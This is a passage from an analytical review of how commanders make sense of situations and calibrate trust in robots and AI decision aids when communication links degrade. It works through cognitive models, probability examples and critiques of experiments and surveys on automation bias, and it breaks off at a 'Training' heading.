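Reframing can be slow, and in one of the project's cases it took two months and a conversation in person. In June 2002 a US officer in Afghanistan learned that a provincial governor had been meeting American adversaries. Most of the officer's colleagues concluded that the governor was anti-American. But the governor supported the new government and had no known ties to the adversaries, so the officer thought he didn't realise how the meetings looked. A second report and an unexplained absence in July moved the officer towards the colleagues' view. Then the absence turned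 out to have an innocent reason, and in late August the officer and a senior leader met the governor and arrived at a third explanation, that he was trying to build good relations with every group in the area.

Sieck and colleagues gave this case, without its ending, to laypeople, trained novices and people with field experience. Of those with field experience, 77% questioned the evidence against the governor, compared with 45% of laypeople. In a second case, US forces in Kosovo withdrew the armoured escort from a bus carrying Serb students, and ridership fell from 60–80 a day to 10. Half of the most experienced participants asked why the students had stopped riding, compared with 4% of the novices. But only three people in the study guessed the real reason, that the students' mothers had forbidden it, and field experience made no difference to accuracy. More experienced participants also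 tended to be more confident.

With only three correct answers, the study could hardly have detected a difference in accuracy. Good questions should also help most when they can be answered, and the participants had no way to get answers. Still, the results suggest that experience helps commanders more when they can send someone to find out than when they have to guess.

Most support for the data/frame model comes from interviews and cases like these. Pontis and Blandford (2016), in *Understanding "Influence"*, noted that researchers had not tested it extensively across different tasks, although it was one of the dominant models of sensemaking. The model is also hard to refute, because its six activities can occur in any order and so can describe almost any train of thought.

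### Where the models disagree

Sieck and colleagues reject the idea that people process information in stages. In their view, the frame determines which signals count as data, so a commander who is sure that 3rd Platoon has halted may not register a distant engine as evidence of anything. Endsley replied to critics in *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015) that the three levels were never meant as a strict sequence, and that people also use expectations to decide where to look. On that reading the two models differ mainly in emphasis, but the difference still matters for design. A designer who thinks in levels will tend to put more and better data on the screen, while one who thinks in frames will want to help the commander test an explanation. Sieck and colleagues warn that software cannot give people an understanding of data by condensing it.

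Two of Klein's own findings are also in some tension. In recognition-primed decisions, recognizing the situation brings an action to mind. In the Army study, experts were more likely than novices to try to understand the situation before considering what to do. The likely reconciliation is that a fire chief at an ordinary house fire can act without first working out what is happening, but an officer facing a puzzling governor can't.

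According to the data/frame model, a person needs some explanation to tell relevant reports from noise, which makes the common advice to avoid settling on one early hard to follow. The Army study's evidence was mixed. Officers with field experience considered more explanations than novices did and were readier than laypeople to suspend judgement, but they were no less sure of themselves. A commander who gets few messages probably does best to adopt an explanation early and decide at the same time what report would overturn it. For example, if the commander believes 3rd Platoon has halted, a report of movement on the far side of the ridge would overturn that explanation.

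### Common ground between teammates

All three models mostly concern one person's thinking. A force also needs common ground, the knowledge and assumptions that teammates share and know that they share. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, observe that people in conversation want positive evidence that others have understood them, not just an absence of complaints. This evidence might be an acknowledgement, a reply that makes sense or continued attention. How much evidence they want depends on the purpose; for example, a "roger" is enough for a change of radio channel, but an order to hold fire calls for a read-back.

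Clark and Brennan distinguish four states a listener can be in: not noticing that someone spoke, noticing but not hearing the words, hearing the words, and understanding what the speaker meant. When most links fail at 14:00, the commander does not know which state 3rd Platoon is in regarding the order sent to it two minutes earlier. An automatic receipt from the platoon's radio would show only that the message reached the device.

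Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004), in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, apply these ideas to teamwork. They treat common ground as a continuing process of checking and repair, in which partners make themselves predictable and accept a duty to tell each other if they drop out. In one example, a driver follows a friend's car home from a party. If the driver takes a wrong turn, the friend may conclude that the driver now knows the way, and leave. A jammed robot similarly drops out of the team without being able to tell its partners.

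Shared routines can fill some of the gap because they give meaning to inactivity. If a scout always reports vehicles, silence suggests there are none. But this inference is only as reliable as the link that would have carried the report.

### What trust in a machine rests on

Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, the review that most later work on the subject starts from, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the person is uncertain and vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, and it does not always match trust. An operator may trust an aid but have no time to switch it on, or distrust it and use it anyway because there is too much else to do.

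Lee and See identify three bases for trust in a machine. Performance is what the machine does, including its record. Process is how it works and whether its method suits the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the current job fits that purpose. For example, an operator may trust a supply robot because it has delivered on time all week, because it plans routes in a way the operator understands, or because its makers designed it to carry ammunition over rough ground.

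The standard terms for how people rely on automation come from Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997). Use is the choice to switch automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance, which includes automation bias, and disuse is under-reliance, which includes algorithm aversion. Lee and See's examples of misuse include the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators at some paper mills made the opposite error and refused to use automatic controllers.

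Whether trust leads to misuse or disuse depends on its calibration, or how well it matches what the machine can do. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. An operator who gives nearly the same trust to a robot that succeeds 95% of the time and one that succeeds 60% of the time has poor resolution. Trust can also be specific to a function or a moment. With functional specificity, a person can trust a robot's navigation without also trusting its ability to identify vehicles. Temporal specificity means that trust follows moment-to-moment changes in the robot's capability, which operators need when a link is failing.

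Trust in a machine changes slowly. In a simulated process plant, a fault affected trust most when it occurred and less as time passed, and a simple equation that included this lingering effect accounted for 60–86% of the variation in how operators relied on the automation. Trust depends more on a machine's worst behaviour than on its average behaviour. A small, unpredictable fault also damages trust more than a large, constant one, and people will keep using a faulty machine if they know about the fault beforehand. A robot that always stops when it loses satellite navigation may therefore keep more of its operators' trust than one that usually continues correctly but sometimes goes off course.

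Distrust can also sustain itself. People learn what a machine can do mostly by relying on it, so an operator who has stopped using a robot gets no new evidence that might restore trust. This is less of a problem for an aid that marks possible targets on a screen, since the operator can watch its suggestions without following them.

### Enough trust for the task

Much research on human-robot teams concerns how to repair trust after a robot makes a mistake. In *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, Webb and Hunt (2026) argue instead for satisficing, which means keeping trust at a level that is good enough for the task. A robot flying near civilians requires far more trust than one mapping an empty building. If trust is too low, the team can build it up. If the robot is nearing the limits of its ability, the team can dampen trust with a timely warning. A person can also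 take over more of the work, which lowers the trust the task requires.

Webb and Hunt draw on an experiment with 22 participants, who each worked with two robots in a space of about 200 square metres while the experimenters interrupted communications. Changes in trust correlated with how closely participants moved in step with the robot they used most. One participant complained that the robot had not come to help and that they would be dead in a real gas leak.

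The correlation doesn't show which caused which, and movement can't indicate trust when the robots are out of sight. The complaint is more informative, because the participant blamed a robot that still worked but that the experimenters had cut off. The experiment also shows a limit of the proposal, because taking over more of the work requires a link and is therefore often impossible when it is most needed. Webb and Hunt want teams to decide, before a mission, when control should pass between people and robots, much as a commander has to plan how decision rights will shift when links fail.

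### When to follow the aid

A simple rule for reliance fits Lee and See's account, although they do not state it: follow the aid when it is likelier to be right than you are, given the cues you have now. "Now" is the difficult part. Suppose an aid that identifies vehicles is right 80% of the time in clear conditions and 60% in degraded ones, and the operator alone is right 70% of the time in both. If half of the decisions fall in each condition, three habits give these results:

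| Habit | Clear | Degraded | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the aid | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| Never follow the aid | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Follow it only in clear conditions | 80% | 70% | 75% |

An operator who learned to trust the aid in clear conditions and keeps following it in degraded ones loses ten percentage points of accuracy there. Averaged over both conditions, that operator does no better than someone without the aid. An operator who learned to distrust the aid in degraded conditions and still distrusts it when conditions clear also loses ten points in the clear conditions.

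The benefit in the bottom row depends entirely on knowing which condition applies. If the operator recognises the condition correctly with probability *q*, average accuracy is 65% plus 10*q* points. Perfect recognition gives 75%, and guessing gives 70%, the same as the operator could achieve alone. A small warning that the aid's data feed has stopped may therefore raise accuracy as much as a sizeable improvement in the aid.

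Training can hide the problem. If only one decision in ten falls in degraded conditions, an operator who always follows the aid is right 78% of the time, against 79% for one who follows the rule. Few people would notice a difference of one percentage point, so months of exercises with good links could teach operators to always follow the aid, a habit that becomes harmful on the first day of a war.

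An aid can still be worth following when its data get worse. The example holds the operator's accuracy at 70% throughout, but poor links usually hurt people too. If the operator's accuracy falls to 55% in degraded conditions, the aid at 60% is still the better guide. The choice should depend on which is more accurate at the time, but operators may misjudge their own accuracy as well as the aid's. Lee and See report that people with high confidence in themselves and low trust in the machine tend to take manual control, whether or not either feeling is justified.

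The rule also counts all errors alike, so before opening fire a commander still has to weigh the cost of a wrong act separately.

### What a silent robot tells the commander

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows why silence is so hard to read. Suppose a robot has a 5% chance of being lost, meaning destroyed or disabled, and that a lost robot is always silent. In ordinary conditions a working robot falls silent 2% of the time. The chance that a silent robot is lost is then

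0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02) ≈ 72%.

If jamming silences working robots half the time, the chance is

0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5) ≈ 10%.

Of 1,000 robots, 50 are lost and silent with or without jamming. In ordinary conditions, only 19 working robots are also silent, so most silent robots are lost. Under jamming, 475 working robots are silent, so only a small minority of the silent robots are lost. A commander who still assumes that most silent robots are lost will send people to look for robots, most of which are working.

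The other robots can help show which figure applies. Suppose the commander thinks jamming is as likely as not. If only one of the eight reconnaissance robots is silent, jamming is unlikely, and the silent robot has about a 68% chance of being lost. If all eight are silent, jamming is almost certain, and each robot has just under a 10% chance of being lost. These figures assume that losses are independent and that jamming affects each robot separately. An ambush that destroyed several robots at once would look much like jamming, and so would a hill that blocked all their signals.

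Waiting helps distinguish a lost robot from one that is out of contact only if the link outages are intermittent. If jamming has an independent 50% chance of blocking each scheduled check-in, a robot that misses three in a row has about a 30% chance of being lost, and one that misses five has about a 63% chance. If the same robots stay jammed throughout, missed check-ins after the first provide no further evidence that a robot is lost.

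Silence about the enemy has the same problem. Suppose there is a 30% chance of enemy vehicles near the bridge, and a robot there has orders to report any it sees. If the link loses 2% of reports, silence from a working robot reduces the chance of vehicles to below 1%. If the link loses half, silence reduces it only to about 18%. A commander used to good links could easily treat silence over the poor link as equally strong evidence that no vehicles are there.

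Lee and See describe a related distinction between machines that signal trouble and machines that signal that all is well. A failed link causes false reassurance if the machine signals only trouble, and a false alarm if it signals that all is well. The false alarm is usually safer, but a force that is hiding cannot send regular "all well" messages and may have to accept the risk of false reassurance.

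### What poor links take away

Failing links affect the three bases of trust unequally. The operator loses evidence of performance first, because they can no longer see whether the robot arrived or whether the vehicle it identified was a tank. Evidence of process also becomes scarce, since a narrow link may carry the robot's answer but not the video or intermediate steps behind it. The operator still knows the machine's purpose, having learned it before the mission. Trust then rests largely on purpose, the basis least sensitive to how the machine is currently performing.

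Inertia makes this worse. An operator whose own judgement is right 70% of the time might expect the aid to be right 80% of the time when its real accuracy has dropped to 60%. If each outcome the operator sees closes, on average, 30% of the gap between expected and real accuracy, the expectation falls to about 70% after two outcomes. If only one outcome in five gets back over the link, that takes about ten decisions.

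Frames go uncorrected in the same way. People begin to question a frame when they notice information that does not fit it, and a failed link blocks that information along with everything else. The old symbol stays where it was on the map, still consistent with the old explanation. Jamming also gives the commander an excuse to keep the frame. If a broken message seems to place 3rd Platoon beyond the ridge, the commander can easily blame the bad link for the odd location and leave the map unchanged.

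Some of these cues are easy to replace. A display can show the age of every report and the area a unit could have reached since. A decision aid can show which of its inputs have stopped, and a robot can store its outcomes and send them when the link returns. Before the links fail, the commander can also write down what should happen by when, then check late reports against those expectations.

### Shared errors and deception

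An operator who cannot check an aid directly may take some reassurance from agreeing with it, but how much depends on whether the two tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the aid answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time and the operator 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, they are right about 90% of the time when they agree. If one case in ten is a decoy that fools both, but their errors are otherwise independent and their overall accuracies are unchanged, that figure falls to about 84%. If the operator only reads the aid's answer off the screen, their agreement provides no further evidence that the answer is right.

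When links are poor, people and machines are more likely to make the same errors, because both rely on the few reports that still get through. In Ramos's firefight, the machine-gun team that confirmed the snipers' report had the same problem without any software. Operators can reduce the risk by forming a view before seeing the aid's answer, or by using a source that the aid doesn't, such as a phone call to the platoon or a look out of the vehicle.

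Deception exploits how people begin to make sense of a scene. Sieck and colleagues found that people usually base their first explanation on one or two key facts, and consider three or four at most. So an enemy needs to falsify only a few early reports. The commander then looks for more data of the same kind, and explains away some of what does not fit. Kennedy (2021), in *OODA Loop 2.0*, a thesis by a US Marine officer, makes a similar point about the Marines' favourite model of decision-making, the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. John Boyd, who invented the model, paid most attention to orienting, but Kennedy argues that commanders cannot take observations at face value once they come through networks of sensors and software.

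Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, warn of an "algorithmic monoculture," in which many headquarters use similar AI systems and so miss the same novelty or deception. A fleet of robots running the same software carries the same risk. Human staffs are not fully independent either, because they share training and doctrine.

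### Does AI erode commanders' intuition?

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat are most concerned that relying on machines could gradually weaken officers' *coup d'œil*, the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz's term for a commander's ability to grasp the essentials of a confused situation at a glance. They argue that officers acquire this ability through experience and repeated independent judgement, and that an officer who habitually accepts a machine's recommendations gets less of both. They want military academies to make officers record the reasoning behind their decisions, have colleagues challenge it, and keep non-digital methods in use as a fallback.

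Experiments have found that people often follow bad advice, but this does not show that their own judgement declines over time. Some more direct evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared unaided colonoscopies at four Polish centres before and after doctors there began using AI to spot growths. The share of these examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres could explain part of the fall, and spotting growths on video is a narrower skill than command.

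The main reply is that this intuition may not be as good as its defenders suppose. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Klein and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who had long disagreed about expert judgement, concluded that intuition is trustworthy only where the environment has regular patterns and people get enough practice and feedback to learn them. A fire chief may attend hundreds of fires, but few generals command in more than one or two wars, and the enemy tries to make the patterns misleading. Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, adds that stress, uncertainty and organisational pressure also make human decisions less reliable. The Army study gives further reason for caution, since its experienced officers were confident and asked better questions but were no more accurate.

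This reply is stronger for senior commanders than for platoon leaders, who can practise reading ground and fields of fire hundreds of times and quickly see the result. It also assumes the aid will be available. A commander with working links might accept some loss of unaided skill in exchange for better decisions overall, as most people did with mental arithmetic. But under jamming the aid gets worse or disappears, and the commander then needs the skill that was lost.

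The reliance rule can even speed up the loss of skill. Suppose that disuse lowers the operator's unaided accuracy from 70% to 55%. Under the rule, the operator used to rely on their own judgement in degraded conditions, but must now follow the aid, which is 60% accurate. Each time they correctly follow it, they lose a chance to practise. Accuracy in degraded conditions has fallen from 70% to 60%, although nobody has misused the aid.

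Regular practice without the aid is the obvious remedy, and it may not need to take long. In a flight simulation that Lee and See describe, participants who took back an automated monitoring task for ten minutes were substantially better at detecting the automation's failures afterwards. That result concerns vigilance over a single session, so it does not establish how many hours a year a company commander would need to maintain their judgement. Exercises with the aid switched off would at least measure how well commanders do alone, which is half of what they need to know to apply the reliance rule.

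## Experiments and surveys on reliance on machine advice

The reliance rule describes how people should use an aid. Most experiments on how people actually use one follow a simple procedure. A person answers a question, sees a machine's advice and may then change the answer. The experimenters know the right answer and control when the advice is wrong, so they can count how often people follow bad advice and reject good advice. Most participants have been students, doctors or people recruited online, and only a few experiments have involved the military.

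### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. To match the cadets, they used only civilians who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants used an aircraft's wing taper, wing tips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or to an adversary. They did five untimed practice rounds with feedback, then ten timed rounds, five easier and five harder. In the easier rounds they had ten seconds and could see enough of each feature to work out the answer. In the harder rounds they had seven seconds, and one feature could be completely hidden.

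After each answer, a "team member" recommended "friendly" or "enemy," and the participant could keep the answer or change it. The experimenters randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had finished extensive testing or was still in testing, and whether its advice was right. In a ninth condition, participants learned that their team could not reach them, and their first answer stood.

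In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. Cadets also paid more attention to testing. They changed 8.5% of their answers when the adviser had finished testing and 4.6% when it had not, while the public's rates were 11.7% and 11.4%. The paper's summary tables give overall switching rates of 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, about twice the rates in its text, and the paper does not explain the difference. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to either group. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, possibly because of their military education and their exposure to AI.

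### What the percentages count

The figures of 3.9% and 9.0% are lower than the risk they seem to describe, because they appear to be percentages of all easier rounds with AI advice. The advice was correct in about half of those rounds, so nobody could have gone wrong by following it. Kahn and colleagues list totals of 516 rounds for cadets and 1,592 for civilians, which are close to the numbers expected if every easier round with AI advice was counted. Four of the nine conditions involved an AI, so 236 cadets doing five easier rounds each should have received AI advice about 524 times, and 702 civilians about 1,560 times.

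| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| All rounds | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 | 143 |
| As a share of all rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| As a share of rounds with wrong advice, if these were half | 7.8% | 18.0% |
| Counted as "algorithm aversion" | 229 | 718 |
| As a share of all rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| As a share of rounds with correct advice, if these were half | 89% | 90% |

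The paper's own regression supports this reading. It uses only rounds with wrong advice and, after adjusting for differences between the groups, predicts error rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. These figures are a better guide to the danger of a bad recommendation. They imply that roughly one cadet in twelve would follow it, rather than one in twenty-five.

The "aversion" figures have a more serious problem, because they almost certainly include people who already had the right answer, saw the AI agree and sensibly kept it. If the figures counted only people who disagreed with correct advice and refused to change, cadets' first answers must have been wrong in at least 89% of the rounds with correct advice. That is very hard to believe, since cadets were right in 77% of the practice rounds.

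Kahn and colleagues report that cadets and civilians were both much more prone to aversion than to automation bias, and that cadets were no less averse than civilians. Neither conclusion is reliable if most of the people counted as averse actually agreed with the advice. The true rate of aversion, among people who were wrong and received correct advice, could be well above or below 45%.

### Why the cadets made fewer errors

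The gap in following wrong advice is large and remains after the correction, but it is less clear that better-calibrated trust explains it. Advice from the fully tested adviser was no more accurate than advice from the one still in testing, since the experimenters set both at random. Cadets responded sensibly to a label, but they had no chance to learn how good the adviser was, so the experiment cannot show that their trust matched its reliability.

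Cadets were also better at the task. The public scored 52% in practice, close to the 50% expected from guessing on a two-way choice. Someone who is more or less guessing can reasonably follow an AI that has supposedly passed extensive tests, even if it turns out to be wrong. Some of the behavior classed as automation bias may therefore be good sense in people who cannot identify aircraft.

The gap remains after the regression adjusts for practice scores. But five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. A person who guesses every time gets four or five right about 19% of the time, so the adjustment probably removes only part of the difference in ability.

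The regression also gives little evidence that exposure to AI protected the cadets from following wrong advice. Their average score on an index of AI knowledge, familiarity and experience was 0.41, against 0.25 for the public, but neither this score nor trust in AI predicted who followed wrong advice. The cadets' advantage could have come from military training, selection, motivation or skill at the task.

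The difference between the public and the cadets could also be due to when they were tested. The public took part in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, after millions of people had received plausible wrong answers from chatbots for more than two years. Kahn and colleagues argue that the comparison still holds because identifying aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology. But they measured willingness to follow an AI, which experience with chatbots could have changed. Repeating the experiment with a new civilian sample would be an inexpensive way to settle this.

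### Errors of omission

The West Point experiment tests only errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice. It does not test errors of omission, the other half of automation bias, which may be more common when links are bad and people can easily mistake silence for a sign that all is well.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with an automated aid and some without. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it on the same events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it in about 65% of cases, even though the gauges contradicted it and the students knew the gauges were reliable.

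Those rates are far higher than the ones at West Point. One important reason is probably that Skitka's students had several jobs to do at once and could use the aid to save effort, while the cadets had only one picture to look at and had already given an answer before the advice appeared. Like the students, a company commander in a firefight has several jobs to do at once.

### A little knowledge of AI

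The civilians in the West Point comparison came from a much larger survey. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave the same aircraft task to 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. They expected reliance to rise and then fall as people learned more about AI, because complete beginners would be wary, people with a little knowledge would be overconfident, and the best informed would know when to check.

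The results followed this curve. The predicted chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least AI background, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. For familiarity alone, meaning how much people had heard or read about AI, the predicted chance rose more steeply, from 19% to 29%, then fell to 22%.

The right-hand end of the curve is uncertain, and the figure of 16% describes very few people. The average background score was 0.23 with a standard deviation of 0.15, so the highest score in the sample, 0.86, was about four standard deviations above the average. Only 25 of the 9,016 respondents answered both knowledge questions completely correctly. Background is also a weak predictor of whether any individual will switch, since the regressions explain at most about 2% of the variation.

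A fall in switching is an improvement only if people are rejecting bad advice and still accepting good advice. Horowitz and Kahn found that, among people who did badly in practice, the share of consequential switches that corrected a mistake rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. This result fits the theory better than the switching rates do, because it takes account of whether the advice was right.

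People's view of their own ability mattered too. Those who got every practice round wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores. It makes sense for people who perform worse to rely more on advice, but this can go wrong if they misjudge who made a mistake. In earlier work that Horowitz and Kahn cite, Chong and colleagues (2022) found that people often blamed themselves for an AI's errors, lost confidence and then relied on the poor AI even more.

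In the survey's harder rounds, which hid a feature, people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answer after AI advice. Relying more on advice when information is poor makes sense if the adviser has better information, but participants had no reason to think the AI did. The harder rounds also allowed less time and always came last, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the hidden feature from that of hurry or tiredness. Kahn and colleagues left these rounds out when they counted errors at West Point because participants could not verify the answer, which is often also true of a commander whose communication links are failing.

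### What officers and cadets say they would accept

In several surveys, military people answered questions about AI without being given a task. Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College conducted most of these surveys. In October 2023, he surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, which many future generals and admirals attend.

Lushenko (2023) describes one of these surveys in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. It covered four arrangements, in which either a human or a machine oversees either battlefield or strategic decisions. A human directing machines in battle is called a "centaur," after the creature with a human head and an animal's body, and a machine directing humans is called a "minotaur." Each officer read about one arrangement, or about a military AI with no arrangement specified, and then rated their trust and support on a five-point scale.

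Trust was 18.8% lower than in the unspecified case when a machine oversaw strategy, and 10.5% lower when a human did. Officers supported machine oversight in battle more than any other arrangement, but they trusted it less than they supported it. Lushenko calls this gap a serious problem, because officers may adopt systems that they do not believe will work. Their position may also have been reasonable, since a person can support buying a system because rivals are buying it and still intend to watch it closely.

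Lushenko and Sparrow (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War*, challenged the assumption that young soldiers will trust AI automatically. Kahn and colleagues write that this line of work finds a "conservative understanding of the appropriate use and oversight of AI." In a podcast with Henschke, *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, Lushenko reports that cadets can be trained to trust and support machine-directed warfare about as much as they now trust AI for strategy. Sparrow warns that people who have grown up with a technology may be less critical of it than they should be.

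That warning also applies to training. Teaching cadets to trust a system is useful only if the system is trustworthy, and neither attitude survey measures trustworthiness.

Another survey of the war college officers gives more detail about what they want from a machine. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, used a conjoint experiment, a market research method in which people rate invented products whose features vary at random. Averaging many ratings shows how much each feature matters. *Trust but Verify*, an earlier Modern War Institute summary of the same research, reports a sample of nearly 100 officers and more than 800 ratings. Each officer rated nine military technologies in an imagined war against a major power.

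| Change in the described technology | Change in trust, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| The most civilian deaths instead of 0–2 | −0.31 |
| Maximum instead of moderate precision | +0.11 |
| Full autonomy instead of control shared with a human | −0.09 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
| Collecting intelligence instead of carrying out strikes | +0.07 |
| High instead of medium contribution to the mission | +0.05 |

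The officers answered on a five-point scale, so a change of 0.11 is a little under half a point and 0.31 is about one and a quarter points. Civilian deaths mattered far more than any other factor. Whether China or Russia had adopted the technology made no measurable difference, which is surprising because people often cite rivals as a reason to adopt it quickly. The officers were a convenience sample, so the figures may not hold for the wider force.

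None of the nine features covered what the machine does when it loses contact, so the officers' preference for shared control may assume a link that would not be there. The survey does not show whether officers who rate shared control highly would prefer full autonomy or a machine that is useless under jamming, a choice that a commander of a mixed force has to make.

In November 2023 Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains officers at civilian universities. The cadets were more trusting than the senior officers and more willing to work with less accurate machines, particularly when the machines contributed most to the mission.

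### Stated trust and measured reliance

In an experiment at West Point, other cadets seldom followed bad advice, so this last survey is not enough to conclude that young officers will. The cadets in the experiment were enthusiastic about AI in general, but those who thought it less accurate than humans outnumbered those who thought it more accurate by 6.9 percentage points. Among the civilians, those who thought it more accurate led by 26.6 points. Within the experiment, however, a person's trust score did not predict whether they followed wrong advice.

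*Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, 2009) reports a similar gap between belief and behaviour in a task closer to combat. Twenty-four people decided whether to shoot at simulated soldiers, using an aid that queried the transponders friendly soldiers carried. If no reply came, the aid showed "unknown," which could mean an enemy or a friend whose transponder had failed. People who trusted the aid more relied on it more, but their reliance did not correlate with how reliable they believed it was.

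Surveys are probably a better guide to what officers will buy, permit or put in their plans than to what they will do in the seconds after a machine makes a recommendation. Those earlier decisions matter too, because an officer who distrusts strike drones may never send them. But watching people use the aid is a better way to predict errors.

### Showing uncertainty and warning of trouble

The simplest remedy is to tell people how reliable the aid is. Wang and colleagues told half of their participants the aid's reliability and left the other half to work it out. The informed half adjusted their shooting decisions more appropriately when the reliability changed. The aid's "unknown" signal was a kind of silence, so this result is one of the more relevant to a commander with missing reports.

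An overall reliability figure for an aid is less useful when its reliability changes from minute to minute. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, had 30 instructor pilots fly 28 approaches each in a simulator, with an aid that diagnosed ice on the wings or tail. The right response depends on where the ice is, so a wrong diagnosis can cause a stall. Half of the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, and half saw a continuous display of its current confidence. The pilots who saw the display had significantly fewer stalls and more often reversed their first response when it wasn't working.

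A system can warn people only when they seem to be relying on it too much, instead of displaying its confidence all the time. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive Trust Calibration for Human-AI Collaboration*, had 116 people inspect roads for potholes with a simulated drone. They could leave the inspection to the drone or do it by hand, and bad weather made the drone less reliable. When people kept using the drone in conditions where they would have done better themselves, a simple alert significantly improved their choices. A commander needs a similar warning when an aid's data feed stops. But the experimenters knew exactly how reliable the drone was in each kind of weather, while the reliability of a military system under a new form of jamming may be unknown.

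The wording of a chatbot's answers affects how much people rely on them. Kim and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, gave 404 people medical questions and answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it less and got more questions right. Impersonal wording such as "it's not clear" had a weaker effect. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that people generally overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers, and that longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no better. Matching the wording to the model's internal confidence narrowed the gap between perceived and actual accuracy.

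All of these displays depend on the machine estimating its own reliability accurately. Deception is likely to defeat them, because a good decoy produces a wrong answer with a high confidence estimate.

### Explaining the machine's reasoning

Agent transparency means showing a person a machine's goals, reasoning, and predicted outcomes. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado and colleagues (2016) tested its effect on people directing a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles. A planning agent offered two plans for each mission, and the one it ranked first was not always the better one. Some displays showed only the plans, some added the agent's reasoning, and some also added its predictions and uncertainty. People chose the better plan more often when the displays showed more information, and they did not take longer or report a heavier workload.

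More detail about a machine's advice does not always help people use it well. In *The Effect of Agent Reasoning Transparency on Automation Bias* (2016), Wright and colleagues had people guide a convoy of three vehicles while a planning agent suggested route changes, 66% of which were correct. People who saw the agent's reasons accepted fewer bad suggestions than people who saw none. A third group saw both the reasons and the age of the agent's information. This group did worse and accepted more bad suggestions than the group that saw only the reasons.

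This finding casts doubt on the common-sense advice to display the age of every report. Participants had to work out what an age of several hours implied for a particular threat on a particular road, while also watching for danger and answering messages. A display that worked this out for them, for example by drawing the area in which a unit could now be, might avoid the problem, though this is a guess that would be fairly easy to test.

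Outside the military, explaining a machine's advice has often made people more willing to accept it, whether or not it was right. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found this in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, in which people classified reviews and answered questions from a law school admission test. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2023) offers a convincing reason for the mixed results. In five studies, 731 people solved mazes with the help of an AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze unaided, but people skipped checking when it was still hard work.

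A useful explanation for a commander therefore points to something checkable, such as "two vehicles by the barn, seen at 13:52," with the image attached. If the link can carry only the text, the explanation will sound just as persuasive but be much harder to check.

### Making people decide first

People can also form their own judgement before they see the machine's. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of making 199 people think harder about an AI's advice on the nutritional content of meals: deciding first, waiting for the advice, or having to ask for it. As a group, these designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did. Participants liked the most effective designs least, and the designs mainly helped those who enjoy effortful thinking.

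Deciding before seeing a machine's advice can also make people stubborn. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with an AI. Those who recorded a provisional view before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion.

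All participants in the aircraft experiments received this remedy, because they had to answer before seeing the advice. Their rates of automation bias are therefore probably lower than they would be with a system that shows its recommendation first, as many do.

Whether to require a first judgement from the operator depends on which error does more harm and how much time there is. Requiring one seems worth the delay before opening fire. For routing a supply robot, it would probably waste the operator's time and lead them to reject good routes.

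### Training

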